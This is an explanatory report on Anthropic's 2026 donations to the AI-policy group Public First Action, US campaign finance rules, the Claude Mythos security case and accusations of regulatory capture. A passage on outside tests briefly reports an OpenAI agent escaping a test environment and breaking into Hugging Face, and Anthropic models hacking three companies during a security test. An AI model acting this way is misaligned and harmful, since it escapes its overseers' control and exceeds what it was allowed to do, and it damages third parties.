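# Anthropic's $40 million for AI policy advocacy in the United States, 2026

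## The two donations and the rules on political money

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude AI models. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for government safeguards on AI. Anthropic announced one $20 million donation in February and another in July. Over the same months, the company spent record sums on lobbying the federal government and gave congressional offices a draft AI safety bill.

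Anthropic says its own models' abilities, particularly the Claude Mythos line's skill at finding security flaws in software, show why the most capable AI systems need binding rules. Some lawmakers and officials believe the company wants rules that a large developer can afford and smaller rivals cannot. That would be regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry bends the rules, or the people who enforce them, to its own advantage. Some AI safety advocates, by contrast, think Anthropic asks for too little.

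All of these positions depend partly on what the $40 million could lawfully buy, and much of the early press coverage got that wrong.

### What Anthropic gave, and on what terms

Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million, for Public First Action, on 12 February 2026. It described the recipient as a new bipartisan 501(c)(4), the tax-code category for advocacy nonprofits. The company complained that no federal AI framework was expected soon, and that few groups were organising in favour of safeguards while "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. It did not say whether Public First Action could spend the money on elections.

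Public First Action is not a political action committee (PAC), a body that exists to raise and spend money on elections, and according to Anthropic it is not allowed to spend these donations on elections. Journalists assumed that it could. *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (Rozen, 2026), published by Reuters on the day of the announcement, reported that the company would spend the money to back political candidates. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) implied that the money would go to the candidates themselves. With congressional elections due in November, readers had good reason to take this for campaign money.

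That restriction became public about two months later, in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, had asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the federal ban on political contributions by government contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had barred the use of its donation to influence federal elections. Transformer conceded that it had made the same mistake as everyone else in its earlier coverage. It also argued that the confusion had probably helped Public First Action by making it look like a stronger opponent than it was, and may have drawn in other donors. This is plausible, though Transformer quoted no donor or politician who had acted on the false impression.

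When Anthropic (2026) announced the second $20 million on 21 July, it said that both donations were exclusively for public education and policy work, and that neither could be used to influence a candidate's election at federal, state or local level. This restriction is wider than the one Anthropic stated in April. Rozen reported that Public First Action was already backing Marsha Blackburn in February, when she was running for governor of Tennessee, a state office. Anthropic's money could have gone into that race under the April wording alone, but not under the July wording. In both cases, the evidence for the terms is Anthropic's own statement.

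Anthropic is the largest publicly named donor to Public First Action, but most of the group's money came from other donors, most of them unnamed. On 30 June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had then given only its first $20 million, less than a quarter of the total. Adding the July donation brings its share to at most 40%. These figures contradict a common description of the network around Public First Action. Citation Needed's *Public First*, an entry in a database of political influence, calls the network "funded chiefly" by Anthropic.

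### Public First Action and Leading the Future

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, launched Public First Action in late 2025. Stewart has also chaired the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, since October 2025, according to the institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025).

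The organisation works alongside three super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors and may not give to candidates. Defending Our Values PAC, led by Stewart, supports Republicans. Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by Carson, supports Democrats. Public First PAC supports candidates of both parties. The name "Public First" can therefore refer to a nonprofit that received Anthropic's money or a super PAC that did not, which may explain some of the confusion in the coverage.

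Anthropic's February announcement listed four policy priorities for the organisation and the politicians it would work with:

- transparency rules that let the public see how the leading AI companies manage risk;
- a strong federal framework for AI, and opposition to any federal override of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals;
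- targeted regulation of the nearest serious dangers, namely biological weapons and cyberattacks that AI makes easier.

The group also calls for whistleblower protection, as noted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*. A day after the first donation, it was pressing candidates to make their views on AI clear, aiming to make AI policy a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

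Stewart and Carson set up the group to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours lighter AI regulation. The network's main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and told Reuters in February that it had raised $125 million. It says it favours a single federal standard, but Public First Action says the network is fighting regulation outright.

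### State AI laws and the 2025 executive order

The dispute over a federal standard is mostly about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress can replace state rules with a national rule, or cancel them and put little or nothing in their place. In February, Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed something stronger than what the states already had.

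By early 2026 several states had passed AI laws and others were considering them, but Congress had enacted no general framework. The best practical argument for one national standard is that a developer selling across the country has to meet each state's requirements separately. The counterargument is that state laws were the only binding rules, so removing them before Congress passed a replacement would leave AI without binding rules for an unknown period.

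Opponents of state regulation tried that route in 2025 with a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, according to Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so the state laws remained, and opponents still needed a court ruling or an act of Congress to overturn them.

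This was the situation when Anthropic made its first donation. Briefly reported in *Anthropic to donate $20m to US political group backing AI regulation* that Public First Action opposed federal efforts of this kind, including the December order. Blackburn, one of the first candidates the group supported, had opposed the effort in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws.

### Four legal channels

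A company may not give its own money to a candidate for federal office, according to *Basics for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law. A company and its staff may still donate to a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC, run a PAC funded by employees, and engage in registered lobbying.

#### Donations to a 501(c)(4)

Anthropic gave the $40 million to the type of nonprofit covered by section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. According to the IRS, the federal tax authority, a 501(c)(4) must operate primarily to promote social welfare. Lobbying for laws that bear on its programmes counts towards that purpose and can be its main activity. Supporting a candidate does not count, but the organisation may still do so as long as this is not its primary activity, and it may owe tax on what it spends that way. An ordinary charity, under section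 501(c)(3), may do no campaign work and only a limited amount of lobbying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025).

The meaning of "primary" is not very clear. According to Transformer, practitioners have usually taken it to mean that political work must stay below half of an organisation's spending, but the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* notes persistent questions about how to measure campaign activity. Anthropic's restriction covers only its own money, so if the one-half reading is right, each Anthropic dollar that Public First Action spends on education or lobbying allows the group to spend nearly one more dollar from other donors on elections before campaign work becomes its primary activity.

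The line between educating the public and influencing a vote is also unclear. In the spring Public First Action ran advertisements that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and urged viewers to call and ask him to stand firm on AI safeguards. The advertisements did not ask anyone to vote for him, so they did not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules. In July the group announced a $15 million project to support Republican lawmakers who had backed AI guardrails, beginning with more than $7 million of advertising that featured four members of Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Anthropic promised that its money would not "influence" an election, but it did not define the word in its July announcement. On a strict reading, praising a sitting politician in an election year is influence,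 though a campaign finance lawyer might well disagree.

Federal election law does cover some of this advertising. An "electioneering communication" is a broadcast, cable or satellite message that names a federal candidate, reaches the relevant voters and runs within a set period before an election, whether or not it asks for a vote. *Public First Action Inc*, a page in the FEC's public database, lists the group as a filer of reports on such messages.

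Tax-exempt organisations generally do not have to disclose their contributors' names to the public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. A 501(c)(4) no longer has to report the names routinely to the IRS either. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) require it only to keep them in its records and produce them on request, although the size of each large contribution is open to public inspection. Anthropic announced both gifts, but it could have given the whole $40 million without its name appearing on the group's public tax return.

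#### Donations to a super PAC

A company that wants to pay for election advertising can give any amount to a super PAC, a type of committee that arose after the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010 and a related case, *SpeechNow*. Super PACs may spend without limit for or against a candidate, but only independently of the candidate's campaign. In *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (22 July 2026), Reuters described committees linked to Public First Action as having "donated to" several candidates. A super PAC cannot donate to candidates, but it can buy its own advertisements supporting them.

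Super PACs must report their donors to the FEC, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the original source of the money may stay hidden. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the filing names only the 501(c)(4), not its donors. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs in this way when Transformer published *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The article found this awkward for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top issue. Since Anthropic had barred electoral use of its gift, the $5.5 million had to come from other donors, who remain anonymous. Leading the Future, by contrast, takes its money directly and names its donors, though it also funds a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI.

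The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals, national banks, federally chartered corporations and federal contractors as barred from using this channel. The ban on contractors prompted Transformer's question to Anthropic. According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)*, it applies to any company that holds or is bidding for a federal contract. It starts when negotiations begin or the agency requests proposals, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work is complete or the negotiations end, whichever comes later.

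The ban covers more than super PAC donations. A contractor may not give to any person "for any political purpose or use", so a gift to a 501(c)(4) for federal election work would also break the rule. To give to a 501(c)(4) safely, a contractor would need a restriction like Anthropic's. The spokesperson did not give this as the reason for the restriction in the reply that Transformer printed. The July terms also go further than the ban requires, because federal law allows contractors to spend on state and local elections.

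The ban applies to a contractor but not to its employees, who may give their own money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May. Federal Election Commission filings made the donation public in mid-July, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists six donors who work at Anthropic and who together gave about $3.15 million of the $4.91 million that the committee had raised by the end of September.

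#### A PAC that employees fund

On 3 April 2026 Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, a conventional corporate PAC, which election law calls a separate segregated fund. The company may pay to set it up, run it and ask for contributions, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) extends that permission to federal contractors. But the money that goes to candidates must come from individuals. AnthroPAC's comes from employees, who may each give up to $5,000 a year voluntarily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

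Unlike a super PAC, such a committee can give directly to candidates, in small amounts. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists a limit for a new PAC of $3,500 per candidate per election, with primary and general elections counted separately. The limit rises to $5,000 once the PAC has been registered for six months, has more than 50 contributors and has supported at least five federal candidates. AnthroPAC reached the six-month mark in early October, a month before the midterms. Even at the higher limit, it would need to make 4,000 maximum contributions to match one of Anthropic's donations to Public First Action. The committee must file regular reports with the FEC and include the company's full name in its official title.

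#### Registered lobbying

Lobbying involves direct contact with lawmakers and officials, and federal law regulates it mainly through disclosure. To count as a lobbyist, a person must, among other criteria, spend at least 20% of their working time for an employer or client on lobbying in a three-month period, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). Under thresholds published by the Clerk of the House, a company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside firm must register if a client pays it more than $3,500.

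GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, describes two kinds of report that a company must file once it registers to lobby. A quarterly lobbying disclosure report states what the company spent on lobbying, which issues it lobbied on, and which parts of government it contacted. A second report, due every six months, covers political contributions. The company and each of its active lobbyists must file this one separately, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. These reports give a fuller picture than the tax return of a 501(c)(4) because they connect a named company to named issues, but they do not record what anyone said in the meetings.

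Anthropic has barred one large pool of its wealth from all four channels. In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), it committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new fund for public benefit work. It chose a limited liability company over a charity so that the fund could give in different ways, but it ruled out using those shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. This restriction does not apply to the rest of the company's money.

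### Timeline, February to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Anthropic announces its first $20 million for Public First Action. |
| 3 April | Anthropic registers AnthroPAC, which its employees fund. |
| April | Anthropic tells Transformer that it barred the use of its donation to influence federal elections. |
| May | Dario Amodei gives $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC. |
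| June | Anthropic publishes its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for testing, outside evaluation, penalties and a power to block dangerous models. |
| 30 June | Public First Action says it has raised more than $80 million. |
| July | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. |
| 21 July | Anthropic announces its second $20 million and says neither donation may influence any candidate's election. |
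| 18 October | Anthropic announces its public benefit fund and rules out political use of the fund's shares. |
| 3 November | Voters elect a new Congress in the midterm elections. |
| 2 December | Transformer's tracker still shows no independent election spending by the Public First super PAC itself, which had transferred $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in June. |

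## Anthropic's stated reason: the security risks shown by Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two donations. In February it cited the general speed of AI progress. It said it had redesigned a difficult hiring test for software engineers several times because new Claude models kept beating it, and that people were already using AI to automate cyberattacks. It also cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. At the time it mainly wanted transparency, along with targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it said that good policy would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

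By July, Anthropic based its argument largely on one model, Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote that the model had discovered thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that such a model could threaten hospitals or the energy grid in the wrong hands. The company had supported several state transparency laws but now considered transparency alone insufficient. It wanted governments to verify developers' safety claims, impose civil penalties and be able to block the most dangerous models, as it had proposed in its Advanced AI Framework.

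This is a real change of position. A transparency law requires a developer to publish what its model can do and how it manages the risks, but it doesn't stop the developer from releasing a dangerous model that it has described honestly. If one release could give attackers thousands of usable flaws, publishing this information would offer little protection.

Mythos can be the stated reason only for the second donation. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, almost eight weeks after the first.

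### How Mythos Preview finds and exploits flaws

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to crash it, steal data or take control. An exploit is a working method of doing so. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical report (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes a fairly simple method. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be and ran the program to test the guess. If it found something, it wrote a report with a demonstration exploit. The researchers ran many copies at once and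 gave each a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy then checked each report and filtered out trivial bugs.

One of the flaws was 27 years old and sat in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of it have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each range but not the start. An attacker could send a start value so extreme that the arithmetic overflowed and one number counted as both below a lower limit and above a higher one. OpenBSD then wrote to an invalid address and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

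The advance in writing exploits was larger. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company worried most about the model's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

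Anthropic therefore did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected companies and open-source developers so they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did. They think attackers could gain the advantage in the short run if AI companies release models carelessly.

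The figure of "thousands" of serious flaws was partly an estimate, which Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from a sample of 198 reports. Outside contractors had checked those reports by April and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know which parts of the code an attacker can reach. If the gap holds for the remaining findings, the number of high-severity flaws would fall by more than two-fifths, which could still leave thousands.

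### What outside tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

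The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents that month involving live systems. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, the day Anthropic announced its second donation. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during a security test. The test had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Neither incident shows what Mythos Preview in particular could do, but they make it hard to argue that these abilities exist only in simulations.

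*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Companies in Project Glasswing reported finding far more flaws after April, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The developers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security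 writer Bruce Schneier (2026) went further. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

In July, Anthropic supported its case by citing the number of flaws that Mythos Preview had discovered, but the outside evidence of a leap is stronger for the model's ability to exploit flaws. Senator Bernie Moreno has accused the company of alarmism, but Epoch AI concluded that the Mythos models' abilities were not just hype, and that making them widely available would probably force everyone to patch software much faster.

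### From the model to the donation

Anthropic has not set out its case as a formal argument. Its statements and technical report suggest roughly this chain:

1. Mythos Preview can find serious flaws and turn them into working attacks.
2. Other developers will soon have similar models, and some may release them without restrictions.
3. Attackers with such a model could do grave damage to essential services.
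4. Voluntary restraint and transparency will not prevent this, so Congress must act.
5. Congress needs public pressure to act, so Anthropic should pay for advocacy.

The tests support the claim about what the model can do, with the reservation about finding flaws. There is also good evidence that the ability is spreading. Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 very close to an early version of Mythos Preview. In November Anthropic cut the time it gives developers to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the details from 90 days to 30, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The spread of this ability makes Mythos look less exceptional, but it also helps the case for rules that bind every leading developer, because one company's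 caution protects people only while its rivals lag behind.

The case for legislation needs more than evidence of these risks. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a dangerous model, without any law requiring it to. In June, OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models, at the government's request. Anthropic can reasonably reply that such restraint depends on each company's goodwill and could end at any time, but that is a judgement about companies' incentives, which cybersecurity tests can't settle.

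The tests also don't show which law Congress should pass. Someone could accept every technical finding and still conclude that the government should spend money on repairing software rather than vetting models. The White House took a step in that direction on 14 July, a week before the second donation, by announcing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to help agencies, infrastructure operators and AI companies find and fix flaws that AI discovers.

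The Mythos evidence has almost no bearing on whether Anthropic should pay for advocacy. That depends on a political claim the company had already made in February, that the opponents of regulation were far better funded. Anthropic said its July donation was meant to raise the salience of the debate, but the April announcement of Mythos had already done that. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an article for the Institute for Law & AI, describes a "remarkable shift" in Washington after the announcement. Officials who had dismissed the security risks of AI began to discuss licensing, and the White House ordered a voluntary testing programme. A possible counterargument is that advocacy is most useful when politicians are already paying attention.

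### Recorded flaws and real attacks

The claim that models like Mythos would cause grave damage is the hardest part of the argument to test, because the damage is mostly predicted. Some relevant figures have appeared since April.

Security researchers record publicly known vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue, where each gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article from KIberblick, a German site about AI. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search code.

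The surge is better evidence about AI in general than about Mythos. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 entries up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Mythos probably contributed more than this, because companies in Project Glasswing also fix flaws in their own products without crediting Anthropic. Anthropic said in its May progress report that the latest release from one partner, Palo Alto Networks, had contained over five times as many patches as usual.

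Attackers are exploiting more flaws as more are recorded, though estimates of the increase differ. VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws exploited has stayed near 1.4%, but because the total has doubled, that is roughly 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with 670 in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google figures showing that exploitation grew by almost 100%. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports a smaller rise found by Cisco's security researchers. Additions to the US government's list of known exploited flaws rose 37% in a year, while recorded flaws rose 105%.

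All of these measures rose, so the stable share is not a good reason to dismiss the risk. But they do not show that AI caused the extra attacks, or how much harm the attacks did. Anthropic warned about hospitals and the energy grid, and in a count of exploited flaws, a flaw used against a power company counts the same as one used against a small website.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. Garrity took this as a sign that the talk of danger was not justified. The low number is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic reports flaws privately so that developers can fix them before attackers learn of them, and few flaws would be exploited if that worked.

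### How few of the flaws have been fixed

Garrity's main criticism was that few of the flaws had been fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and by 2 November it had marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, the company had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total and recorded just 15 more fixes. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 were with maintainers. Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment before publication.

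The 217 fixes look worst beside the total of 37,966 findings, but most of those are candidates that nobody outside Anthropic has checked. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger gives the intermediate stages:

| Stage, at 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
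| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 217 |

By the dashboard's count, maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That rate is low, but much higher than the rate for all candidate flaws. Anthropic's own records are inconsistent (629 versus 217), and Garrity had pointed out a similar discrepancy in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the review against the dashboard and concluded that some of the criticism was correct and some misread Anthropic's figures.

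Garrity also doubted the company's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, given that the ledger lists 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The discrepancy is partly because Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that someone else had already reported. The rate also excludes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of these may be false. In November, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had assessed 34 of 45 new reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

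The slow repairs weaken Anthropic's claim that Project Glasswing lets defenders fix flaws before attackers can use them. They also make its warning more urgent, since thousands of reported flaws remain open while other models become able to find them. Repairs are slow because too few people are available to check and fix code. A government power to block dangerous models would not add people, but it could give those already doing the work more time.

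### The June export controls

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the US government blocked that model and Claude Fable 5, a related model for the general public with safeguards against misuse. It did so without any new law, through an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company said it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply.

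Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. This is the restricted company's own account, and Bullock thought that whether the decision was wise depended on whom one believed about how serious the jailbreak was.

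The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Neither report explains what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

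This episode is arguably better evidence for the claim that Congress must act than anything Mythos did in a test. Bullock argued that the government had been caught by surprise, had used powers never designed for AI, and had given the company no due process. He said legislation was urgently needed even if the decision was right. Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

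The episode also gave Anthropic a reason of its own to want influence in Washington. It had lost its most powerful products the day it received a letter, and a statute with defined tests would make a repeat less likely. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) called the controls an inflection point in the company's dealings with the administration and described a scramble to negotiate. Anthropic announced the second donation three weeks after the controls ended and did not mention them in the announcement.

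The timing fits this reading, but the controls cannot explain the whole $40 million. Anthropic gave the first $20 million in February, before there were any controls, and it said in its 12 June statement that it had already publicly supported a power to block unsafe models. The government had just shown that it could already block a model, so the realistic alternative to the statute was an unpredictable version of the same power. Even a company worried about losing its products could therefore prefer the statute for purely business reasons, and a company thinking only of public safety could prefer it too.

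## The charge that Anthropic wants rules that hold back smaller rivals

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. They say it is using fear of AI to win rules that would cost it little and leave it with fewer competitors.

The accusation predates both donations, but each new proposal has revived it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, Amodei argued that AI was moving much faster than political institutions could. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted the same day that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

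### How a costly rule can help a large company

The critics could be right even if Anthropic's proposals would make AI safer, because a safety rule can also favour the largest companies.

Some compliance costs are about the same for every company. An outside audit of a model takes similar work whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, argues that a large company can easily absorb the cost of the compulsory audits Amodei calls for, while a startup cannot.

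The figures below are invented, as an illustration. They assume a rule that costs every developer $10 million a year.

| | Large developer | Mid-sized developer | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 billion | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of complying | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.02% | 1% | 20% |
| Cost if companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt | $10 million | $10 million | None |

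Suppose there is no exemption, the startup closes, and half of its sales, $25 million a year, go to the large developer. If the large developer keeps half of this as profit, it earns $12.5 million, or $2.5 million more than it spent on complying. But $2.5 million is trivial for a company of that size, so campaigning for the rule would be worthwhile only if the rule shut out many startups, or one that would have grown into a serious competitor. With the exemption, the startup stays open, and the large developer pays to comply without gaining the startup's sales.

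Licensing causes delay as well as expense. A large developer can keep selling its existing models while it waits for approval of a new one. A startup whose only model is awaiting approval has nothing to sell and still has to pay its staff. If it has a year's worth of cash, a three-month wait uses up a quarter of it.

Erickson's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new trunk carrier (a major airline) in 40 years. The comparison is imperfect because the board decided whether the public needed another airline, whereas Anthropic wants the government to decide whether a model is dangerous. A new company can pass a safety test on its own merits, but not a test of whether the market has room for it. It could still lose out if the agency were slow or designed the test badly.

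Safety standards can also favour one way of doing business over another. Suppose a regulator requires developers to monitor their users and cut off anyone who misuses a model. A company that runs its models on its own servers can already do this, but a developer of open-weight models cannot, because anyone can download the models and run them outside its control. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares regulatory capture to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. It sets Amodei's personal motives aside, which is sensible because a rule can shut out competitors whatever its author intended.

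### David Sacks's changing objections

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year, though not always over the same policies.

Sacks first made this charge in October 2025, four months before the first donation, in response to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His complaint at the time was about state laws. He held Anthropic principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

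By July 2026, David Sacks was making the charge in the debate over open models. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" on the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts. He argued against treating Chinese open models as the product of intellectual property theft because he thought it would scare American developers away from using them. His examples were the startups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

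In August Sacks objected to the idea of a federal regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that he predicted models would wait in long queues for approval and the United States would fall behind China. This is mostly an objection to delay, which would affect Anthropic's models too, so it supports the charge of capture only if delay hurts smaller companies more.

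In September, Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together. Sacks replied that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also rejected any approval process that would replace product liability, under which a company pays when its product causes harm. And he questioned the independence of METR, an AI model evaluator that Amodei had suggested to check on the companies, saying it was intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. If that were true, Anthropic's competitors would have good reason to distrust METR's verdicts.

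Product liability is a serious alternative to direct regulation for anyone worried about small companies. It has no fixed entry cost, and a startup with few users will probably face few claims. But liability works mainly after harm has occurred, and no developer could pay for the damage from an attack on the scale that Anthropic warns about. A government can also use both approaches. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, and its AI Act regulates developers directly.

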